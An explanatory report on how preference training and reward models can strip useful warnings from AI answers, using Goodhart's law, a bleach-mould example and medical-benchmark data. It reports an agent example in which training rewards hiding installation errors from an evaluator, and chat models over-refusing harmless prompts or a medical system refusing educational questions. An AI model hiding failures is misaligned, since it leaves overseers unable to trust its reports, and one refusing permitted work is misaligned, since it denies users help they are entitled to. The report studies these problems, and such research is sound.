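# How training on human preferences can remove useful advice: Goodhart's law, perceived quality and actual quality

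## How does a model learn from people's preferences, and where does Goodhart's law come in?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating how probable each possible next piece of text is. The first and longest stage of its training uses very large amounts of existing text, which makes it good at continuing text but not necessarily at answering questions well. Developers therefore add a later stage in which annotators, who are people or AI models used in their place, compare answers and choose the better one. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotators' preference is a stand-in for what helps the person who asked, and stand-ins tend to fail when someone optimises hard for them, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Correct and useful advice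 can disappear from answers because annotators did not reward it.

In this invented example, a user asks how to clean bathroom mould with bleach. Answer A gives the steps and adds "open a window and never mix bleach with ammonia or acidic cleaners". Answer B is the same without that line. Out of every 100 annotators who compare the two, 55 choose B, although none of them objects to safety advice. The missing line is correct, since both mixtures give off poisonous gas.

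### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard pipeline. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. It trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. The contractors then ranked several sampled answers to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

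To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and puts the chance that A wins at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. As A's score rises further above B's, A's chance of winning approaches 100%. The formula can also convert votes into a score difference. If B wins 55% of the time, then r_B − r_A is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it does not change the best policy either.

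The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs this way and trained it to minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one, and close to zero when the reverse is true. If annotators split 55 to 45 over the bleach answers, the average penalty for that pair is lowest when B leads by about 0.20. So a reward model that ranks the answer without the warning first has correctly learned the preference in its training data.

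Rafailov and colleagues note that some developers have a language model, rather than a person, compare answers using a written rubric. For some tasks, such as sums or code, developers can skip preferences and have a program check the result. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts such checks as a regular part of training today. There is no such program for advice about mould, so a person or a model has to judge it.

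### From a score to a changed model

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. The cycle repeats with the adjusted policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this differs from ordinary supervised training in more than its formula, because the policy generates its own training data. As the policy changes, the answers being scored can become less and less like those the annotators compared.

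For that reason developers charge the policy for moving. They maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where β is a number that the developer chooses. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, while the trained policy gives B nine times in ten. B has become 1.8 times as probable as it was, and A one fifth as probable. Take the logarithm of each ratio, average the two with weights of nine tenths and one tenth, and the divergence comes to about 0.37. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

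Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Neither reason concerns whether the annotators were right. With a small β, even a gap of 0.20 can change the policy a lot.

Developers can also use the reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model drafts n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. This too shifts the distribution of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for four drafts and about 6 for a thousand. With the bleach question, the user sees the warning only if every draft contains it or if the reward model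 scores a draft with the warning above all those without it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It rests on a known result about the KL-penalised objective: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

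r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The awkward part is Z, since computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotators' choices that contains nothing except the policy and the reference policy:

P(B beats A) = σ(β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) − β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)))

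With direct preference optimization (DPO), developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using the same kind of loss as for a reward model. When B won a comparison, training raises B's probability and lowers A's, and the change is larger if the policy's implied scores rank A above B. DPO is simpler to run, but its target is still the annotators' choice between A and B.

### Goodhart's law

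Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In July 1975, Charles Goodhart, then a policy adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper on British monetary management at a conference in Sydney. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

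Most people quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. She cited Keith Hoskin, who a year earlier, writing about the history of accountability, had put the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" (Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*). Sources still disagree about who wrote the popular version. Lambert credits it to Hoskin, while FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a reference entry for researchers, places it on page 308 of Strathern's article.

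The older wording is clumsier but fits preference training better, because it is about a regularity. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be real. It fails because it depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In preference training, the regularity is that answers annotators like tend to be good. This may well be true of the reference policy's answers. But training then rewards the policy for producing whatever annotators like, so users get a different mix of answers from the one for which the regularity held.

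*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt: the first two 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant trait on which the third answer scores very high, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who checked this reward against the model's ordinary output would find it informative, because the better of the two common answers also gets the higher reward. But the rare third answer gets the highest reward of all, even though it is the least acceptable.

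The same figures show how best-of-n behaves as optimisation pressure increases. With one draft, the average acceptability is 0.74. With four drafts, it rises to 0.84 because the reward usually picks the first answer over the second. With a hundred drafts, it falls to 0.47 because the third answer appears at least once in 87% of batches and wins whenever it does. This is over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving and begins to get worse. Gao and colleagues have measured such curves in trained models.

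### Where the chain can break

In that example the fault lies in the reward formula, which mixes in a trait that has nothing to do with quality. The bleach example does not need a fault of that kind, because the reward model there can predict the annotators' votes perfectly and still favour B. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines a "proxy gap", the true objective minus the reward that training actually uses, and this covers both cases (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)). For tracing lost advice, though, one number is too coarse. Between what is good for the user and what the policy ends up writing there are several steps:

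actual quality → perceived quality → pooled votes → reward model's score → policy

Actual quality is how well an answer serves the people who ask, including consequences that no annotator sees. Perceived quality is how good the answer seems to an annotator when judging it, and the difference between the two is annotator error. An annotator comparing the bleach answers sees only the two texts. The annotator doesn't know whether the person who asked keeps an ammonia-based glass cleaner in the same cupboard, or what happened in the bathroom afterwards. If the annotator picks B but would have picked A knowing these things, that counts as annotator error, however careful the reading was.

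Votes can lose information even when every judgement is right. Suppose each of 100 annotators judges correctly for their own household. Fifty-five already know not to mix cleaners, so the warning only adds a few seconds of reading for them. The other 45 don't know, and one or two of them would have mixed bleach with something dangerous. B, the answer without the warning, still wins 55 to 45. This report uses "aggregation loss" for the information that disappears when many people's judgements become votes, above all how much each answer matters to each person. The Bradley-Terry formula can't recover that information, because it turns the share of votes into a gap in score. It therefore produces a very large gap for a trivial preference that everybody shares, but none in favour of a serious need that only a minority has. The result also depends on who votes. Ouyang and colleagues say their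 procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

The reward model also has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons to answers that nobody has judged. Lambert distinguishes two ways it can go wrong. It may be unable to represent the preferences, or it may fit accidents of its training data. Either way, its scores differ from the pooled judgements it was supposed to predict, and that difference is reward-model error. On the bleach question, a reward model that had learned to score short answers higher in general might put B ahead by far more than 0.20, while one trained on many comparisons in which warnings won might put A first, against the votes. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies a score for every answer, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) up to a constant, and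 that score can misfit the votes in the same ways.

These errors can add up or partly cancel, and it matters which of them is present. A larger reward model, or more comparisons from the same kind of annotators, can bring the predicted split closer to the real one. If the real split is 55 to 45 in favour of B, the better reward model will more reliably prefer the answer without the warning.

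## When does leaving out correct advice make an answer worse?

Removing the bleach warning does harm only if the answer was better with it, and many correct sentences make an answer worse. For example, bleach fades clothes, corrodes some metals and loses strength in storage, but someone who just wants to get rid of mould has little use for most of these facts. We therefore need a criterion other than correctness to judge whether a sentence belongs in an answer.

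### Weighing a warning

A workable test is to include a piece of advice if its benefit, averaged over everyone who asks the question, exceeds the average cost of reading it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning is worth 100 units to one asker in 20, because it stops that person from breathing poisonous gas. It costs each of the others one unit of time and attention. Its average value per asker is

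0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = +4.05

so the warning should stay, even though 19 readers in 20 would be slightly better off without it.

More generally, if a share p of askers gains b and everyone else loses c, the advice is worth including when p × b > (1 − p) × c. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 1, that means more than one asker in 101 must need it. The prompt can change p, and the wording can change c. If the user mentions twenty years as a professional cleaner, perhaps only one such person in 1,000 needs the warning, and its average value drops to about −0.9. A warning that begins "if you also use an ammonia-based glass cleaner" lets most readers skip the rest. If that cuts their loss to 0.2, the warning is worth including when more than about one asker in 500 needs it.

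Taking an average is a moral choice. *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*, by the economist John Harsanyi (1977), defends it by arguing that an impartial judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Someone who could turn out to be any of the 20 askers would accept a near-certain loss of one unit for a one-in-20 chance of gaining 100. The argument assumes that we can put one person's poisoning and another person's boredom on the same scale. Nobody can measure that directly, so the values of 100 and 1 will always be matters of judgement.

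### The case for leaving things out

By the same arithmetic, a lot of what chatbots have written makes their answers worse. For example, if a stock line telling the reader to consult a professional adds 10 units of value for one asker in 100 and subtracts one unit for each of the others, its average value is −0.89 units. Annotators would then be right to mark it down, and training that removes it would improve the answer.

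Adding warnings can also make people less likely to heed each one. The best evidence comes from hospital software that interrupts doctors with alerts about the drugs they prescribe. In a review of the research, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible, since the alerts often didn't apply to the patient, but the habit may carry over to alerts that do. In an observational study, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. It is plausible that people reading a chatbot's answer behave similarly,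 but neither paper tested this.

If adding a warning makes readers skim past others, judging each warning separately gives the wrong total. For example, a second warning in the bleach answer might be worth 100 units to one asker in 50 and lose each of the others one unit. On its own, it adds an average of 1.02 units per asker. But if it also makes a quarter of the people who need the first warning skim past that one, the answer loses 0.25 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.25 units, so adding the second warning makes the answer worse overall.

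Readers also want to be treated as competent. A pharmacist who asks about a dose doesn't want to be told to ask a pharmacist. An obvious warning can feel insulting, and that irritation counts against including it, as does the chance that the reader stops reading or goes elsewhere. In the example with 100 units at stake, the warning stops being worthwhile once the other readers each lose more than about 5.3 units from it.

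In 2023, several chat models became notorious for refusing harmless requests or burying the answer in caveats. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested for this with *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which only sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused a large share of them. Developers have since made their models much less prone to this, partly by removing warnings.

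In a more recent medical example, a safety check helped or hurt depending on which tasks it was applied to. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a system that their company, TietAI, tested on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical cases from OpenAI. One component checks whether a drug is dangerous for the patient described. For example, if someone asks for a translation of a leaflet recommending loperamide for a patient with diarrhoea and a fever, it can add a warning in the leaflet's language that the drug is unsafe in that situation. Running the check only on documents that would direct treatment raised the overall score by 2.2 percentage points. Extending it to all tasks lowered the score by 13.8 points, because the system began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug. The second figure comes from only 50 cases, so its exact size is uncertain.

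### Is there any quality beyond preference?

A sceptic could argue that if most people who see both answers choose the one without the warning, that answer is better for them, and "actual quality" is just somebody else's preference. This objection has some merit. People usually know more about their own lives than an expert does, and experts have a long record of overruling them for no good reason. On matters of taste, such as tone or layout, readers' preferences may be the only standard.

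Anyone who equates quality with preference has to say whose preference counts, and when. The annotators who compare answers are usually not the people who asked. The person who asked can also change their mind. They may prefer the short answer about bleach at first, then wish they had been given the longer one after mixing bleach with the wrong cleaner. Equating quality with preference gives no reason to favour the earlier preference over the later one.

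Harsanyi's solution was to separate the preferences people show from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. But someone who knew all the facts would already know about the gas and have no use for the warning. Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) avoids this problem by defining what is good for a person as what a fully informed version of them would want for their actual, less informed self. The informed version knows that the actual person is about to reach for the glass cleaner, and wants them to see the warning. The weakness of this account is that nobody can ask this informed self what it wants, and an overbearing adviser can also claim that "you would agree if you knew what I know".

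Another reply is to judge answers by their outcomes, though this may still depend on people's preferences. Someone who ends up in hospital is worse off whichever answer they liked, and we can count hospital visits without asking anyone's opinion. But we also need to decide how many minutes of wasted reading are as bad as one poisoning, and the obvious way to do that is to use what people prefer. Outcomes can also miss what matters to the person. A patient who has chosen not to hear a prognosis may be well served by an answer that leaves it out, even if knowing it would have led to better treatment.

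The two replies agree about the bleach warning, because the asker lacks a fact and doesn't want to be poisoned. They disagree when people knowingly prefer to hear less. Most of the safety advice in question resembles the bleach warning, so the disagreement rarely changes the conclusion, though the size of the numbers is still open to argument.

### Measuring it with physicians' criteria

Following up with everyone who asked a chatbot for advice would be slow and expensive. In medicine, the most widely used substitute is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese benchmark with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation, and the answer gains or loses points based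 on the results.

An annotator comparing two answers may not think of what is missing from them. But a physician writing criteria has to work out what an answer should contain, so an answer loses points for an omission even if it reads well. Completeness is one of HealthBench's five categories of criteria, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that an accurate answer can still fall short on it by omitting important steps, risks or next actions.

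The emergency-referral conversations come closest to the cost-benefit test, because answers can lose credit for unnecessary alarm as well as for missing advice. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) breaks down the 453 conversations in which physicians' majority judgement pointed to a single category: 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and in the other 180 the right advice depended on facts the user hadn't given. A model that told everybody to go to hospital at once would be wrong in 314 of the 453, or 69%. For the uncertain cases, HealthBench's written guidance accepts either a question about the missing facts or an explanation of when the situation would become an emergency, but the criterion itself requires the question. So an answer with a good "go to hospital if" warning but no question could lose credit.

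Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall and in 25.8% of cases involving emergency referrals. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. One possible reason is that physicians fill in missing facts differently, and so make different guesses about how likely the user is to need the warning.

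HealthBench Professional's criteria agree fairly well with medical guidelines. Of its 1,135 criteria, 985 concern clinical matters. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, reports that authoritative guidelines directly support 881 of these 985 and contradict 28. A language model did much of the checking, with manual verification. But agreement with a guideline doesn't measure what happened to a patient who followed the answer. HealthBench scores are still a form of perceived quality, although the judges are much better informed than an ordinary annotator and have thought about what might be missing.

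Physicians may also list more in grading criteria than they would say in an answer. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, answers written by physicians score 43.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, against 59.0 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. These scores could mean that busy physicians leave out things that matter, or that the criteria include things that aren't worth a reader's time.

### Do longer answers score higher because they are better?

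A list of criteria creates an obvious incentive to say more. OpenAI acknowledges this in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a safety and performance report on two of its models. Longer answers can contain more valuable information, it notes, but they also have more opportunities to satisfy criteria. HealthBench Professional therefore comes with a correction:

adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

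The constant c sets the length penalty at 1.47 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. OpenAI applies the same formula to the original HealthBench at 2.99 points per 500 characters, and to HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, at 3.92.

The correction can reverse a ranking. The Korean company NAVER reports both kinds of score for its medical model in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). These results are from HealthBench Hard, with the models' reasoning mode switched off. The lengths are calculated from the difference between the two scores.

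| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Implied average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 4,100 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 1,700 characters |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 2,800 characters |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT, on which KMed-31B is based | 23.0 | 18.5 | 2,600 characters |

Models differ in more than length, so a comparison like this can't isolate the effect of length. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied length deliberately in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asking two models for a concise, ordinary or detailed interpretation of 406 clinical cases in Chinese. From concise to detailed, the median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. Scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 additional characters. They rose for both models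 and both kinds of case, with separate estimates between 0.042 and 0.079. A Chinese character carries more information than an English letter, so these rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

The longer answers may have been better, or they may just have had more chances to match the list. Zhao and colleagues say that their design can't separate these effects, because asking for detail changes both the length and the content. Suppose there are 100 true things to say about a case, and physicians have listed ten of them as criteria. A model that picks 20 statements at random will match two criteria on average, and one that picks 60 will match six. The longer answer scores three times as high and includes more of what the physicians wanted, but the model is no better at telling what matters.

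Evidence from outside medicine suggests that graders aren't simply rewarding length. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had language models answer 24 Taiwanese exam questions and grade the answers against a marking scheme. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, but one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's and earned almost the same average, 0.868 against 0.875. Lin concludes that length was a proxy for how many criteria an answer covered. The study was small and had no human graders, but if the same holds for the clinical cases, the detailed answers probably did contain more of the listed material.

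A model can also score higher by choosing better what to include, without writing more. On the original HealthBench, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 before length correction with an average of 1,514 characters, while the older GPT-5.5 Instant scored 50.9 with 1,922. Training on rubric scores can instead raise the score through extra length. In one of NAVER's experiments, a model scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard before length correction and 3.8 after it. But the training method in *Health-SCORE* (2026) shortened the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

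None of these scores measures whether the additional content was worth reading. The rubric gives credit for a useful line but deducts nothing for a true and useless one unless a criterion penalises it. OpenAI's length correction does deduct points for longer answers, but OpenAI based the size of the deduction on how quickly scores rose with length when it ran models at different verbosity settings, not on readers' time. The bleach warning is 66 characters long, so including it would lower the score on HealthBench Professional by about 0.2 points. If a physician had listed it as one of eleven equally weighted criteria, including it would earn about nine points. If no physician had thought of it, the answer would score higher without it, however many askers needed it.

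Shortening answers without losing anything useful is difficult, even when that is the explicit aim. Cruz and Rey-Blanco told their system to remove filler but keep doses, time limits and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. If those scores include the length correction, as their account of the gain implies, the shorter answers lost about 4.7 fewer points to the correction, so their uncorrected score fell by about 3.6 points. This is a single comparison, and the later score has a sampling error of about 2.3 points, but it suggests that some of the text the system cut as filler had met physicians' criteria.

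## Why would annotators mark down correct and useful advice?

Reading the bleach warning takes an annotator a few seconds and gives them nothing in return. If the warning keeps somebody else out of hospital, that happens later, and nobody tells the annotator. The annotator experiences the extra reading directly but has to imagine the benefit. That can be enough to decide a close comparison against the answer with the warning, even when the annotator reads carefully.

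The annotator is usually not the person at risk. Someone paid to compare answers about mould isn't about to clean any. Annotators can consider other people, but their instructions may discourage it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told annotators to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves, and asked "how happy would you personally be to receive each of the responses?" A person who already knows not to mix bleach with other cleaners can honestly answer that they would be happier without the warning. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data. If a guideline asks for direct answers, a conscientious annotator may follow it by voting against the warning.

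### What an evaluator with a partial view rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what preference training learns when evaluators see only part of what happened. In their model, each possible course of events s has a true value G(s). The evaluator sees only an observation o, and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind it. The evaluator then judges the observation by its average value under that belief:

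perceived value of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The evaluator chooses between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with perceived values as the scores. Lang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons, the reward learned from these choices equals the perceived value up to a constant, assuming that a given course of events always produces the same observation. Training therefore favours the policy whose results look best to the evaluator. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

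Lang and colleagues had software agents in mind, but their model also applies to advice. For the bleach question, a course of events consists of an asker, an answer and what happens afterwards, and the annotator sees only the text of the answer. In the invented figures used earlier, one asker in 20 loses 100 units without the warning, and each of the others loses one unit by reading it. Suppose the annotator believes that only one asker in 200 needs the warning.

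| Answer | True average value | Value the annotator infers |
|---|---|---|
| A, with the warning | −0.95 | −0.995 |
| B, without it | −5 | −0.5 |

A is actually better by 4.05 units, but the annotator rates B about half a unit higher. An annotator who believed the correct figure of one in 20 would have inferred the true values and chosen A, even without seeing the bathroom. Lang and colleagues note that, more generally, perceived and true value would agree on average if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about the world. The harm from a partial view comes from mistaken beliefs about what the evaluator can't see.

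They then split the mistakes into two quantities. Overestimation error is the amount by which perceived value exceeds true value, counted only in the cases where it does, and averaged over everything the policy does. Underestimation error is the same for cases where perceived value falls short. It follows that, on average,

perceived value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

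Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. Its perceived value is higher and its true value is lower. The main theorem of Lang and colleagues is that the overestimation error must then have risen, the underestimation error must have fallen, or both. They call the first "deceptive inflation". They call the second "overjustification" because the policy gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underrating it.

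Switching from answer A to answer B is deceptive inflation by this definition. The average overestimation error rises from almost zero to about 5 units, because the one asker in 20 who needed the warning ends up far worse off than the annotator thinks. The definition applies even though B contains no false sentences, and it does not depend on intent.

In their own example, an agent installs graphics software and can redirect error messages away from the log. An evaluator who finds no message can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, training rewards hiding the errors. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can turn on long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. An evaluator who is too suspicious of an empty log rewards the long ones. With a simulated evaluator,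 the agent's behaviour switched where the mathematics predicted, except in four settings in the second example.

That second example shows the opposite effect. An annotator who suspects that an answer without caveats is careless will reward caveats, including useless ones. So the theory predicts that training on a partial view favours whatever makes a good impression, which can mean too few warnings or too many, depending on the annotator's beliefs. It is compatible both with a model that drops the line about ammonia and with the chat models that added excessive caveats to harmless answers in 2023.

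Even a developer who knew exactly what the annotator mistakenly believed could correct for it only in part. The developer could work out from the bleach votes that the annotator rates A 0.495 units below B. A gain of 100 for askers who need the warning and a loss of 1 for the others would produce that figure, but so would a gain of 5 and a loss of about 0.52. In the second case, the warning isn't worth including even if one asker in 20 needs it. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty "ambiguity" and show that more votes of the same kind can't remove it. Some settings have no ambiguity. When they corrected for a known belief in four settings of their software examples, training found the best policy in three, compared with none without the correction, although they attribute one of the three to luck.

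These results all come from proofs and small simulations. They assume a single evaluator with fixed values whose choices follow a simple formula. Lang and colleagues call that assumption optimistic and expect real evaluators to do at least as badly.

### Seeing what is wrong with an answer in a minute and a half

Annotators also need knowledge to judge the warning well. An annotator who doesn't know that bleach and ammonia give off poisonous gas when mixed may think the warning is padding. An annotator who sees only the answer without the warning would have to think of the hazard unprompted to notice that anything is missing.

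Annotators would also have to judge the advice quickly. Hosking and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them £0.30 for each pair of answers they scored. The median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the median annotator spent less than a minute and a half on each pair, including the time to read the prompt.

The prompts asked for product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles. One group of annotators gave 900 answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, repeating itself or getting facts wrong. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a lasso regression, which gives weight only to the predictors that help, to see how much each kind of error lowered the overall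 score.

Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the answers, so we can't tell from the study whether annotators would have marked them down. The annotators who checked for errors also agreed much more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about facts (0.64). Refusals are easier to spot than false claims, which an annotator may have to look up.

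None of the ten kinds of error covered omissions. The bleach answer without its warning could pass all ten checks, while an annotator might mark the answer with the warning as off topic. The regression is therefore only indirect evidence about omissions. If people give little weight to a false statement they can see, they probably give even less to a missing true one, but Hosking and colleagues didn't test that.

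They did find signs that people form a quick overall impression and let it affect their other judgements. As an attention check, they sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although showing a text under the wrong question doesn't make it less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators decide early that an answer is bad and then expect to find faults in it. Overall scores also depend on what annotators have been asked to look for. Among those who had checked for specific errors first, the overall score tracked nearly all of those errors more closely.

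Tone had a separate effect on annotators' judgments. In a second experiment, with 1,500 answers, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

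| Style | Marked by annotators | Marked by Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators marked fewer errors than the researchers did in every style, even though they had instructions to look facts up. They also ranked the styles in the wrong order. The cautious answers had the fewest errors by the researchers' count, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but annotators marked the most errors in them. The researchers' own figures are rough because the 300 answers covered five styles, so each figure is based on about 60 answers at most. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their judgements are not strictly unbiased.

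The cautious answers also received the lowest overall scores. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores, though people may also perceive an answer as assertive because it is good. It is much less certain that training then makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score, but the two differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. When asked how to make sloe gin, the same Llama 2 model produced a warning that making it could be illegal and the ingredients toxic, along with advice against it.

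### Refusals, hedges and warnings

Discussions of safety and preference data often conflate refusals, hedges and useful warnings. A refusal withholds the answer, a hedge expresses doubt about it or avoids commitment, and a useful warning adds a fact about a hazard to an otherwise complete answer. Someone can dislike refusals and hedges and still be glad of a useful warning. "Never mix bleach with ammonia", for example, is an assertive sentence, so a dislike of cautious prose needn't count against it.

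There is good evidence that people dislike hedges. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) broke down the choices of human users and 32 language models by the properties of the answers. People clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits, and were less sensitive to errors. Advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo gave more weight to correctness, clarity and harmlessness, so AI annotators may make different mistakes from human ones. The finding about admitted limits may not apply to the ammonia line, which is about the cleaner rather than about the model, as "I'm not able to check current prices" is.

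In the widest survey of such preferences, *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets for patterns without deciding beforehand which ones to look for. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as sums and coding problems. For each pair of answers, they turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists down into a few recurring components, then found 32 ways in which the answers in each dataset tended to differ. A typical pair differed in about four of them. A language model described each difference, and the researchers discarded descriptions that didn't match the data well enough. They then estimated how much each remaining difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing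 for length.

A preprint of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists the features of every dataset. The features closest to refusals, hedges and warnings are below, with the change in win rate in percentage points. On the LMArena website, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote on the answers. The Reddit data compare comments by their upvotes, and the other datasets come from research projects or AI developers.

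| Dataset | Refusing | Hedging | Cautionary advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request: −31 | Disclaimers and noncommittal framing: −21 | None found |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests: −14 | Uncertain or deflecting: −14 | None found |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request: −34 | Definite answer instead of hedging or refusing: +9 | None found |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement: +44 | Uncertain instead of answering: −10 | None found |
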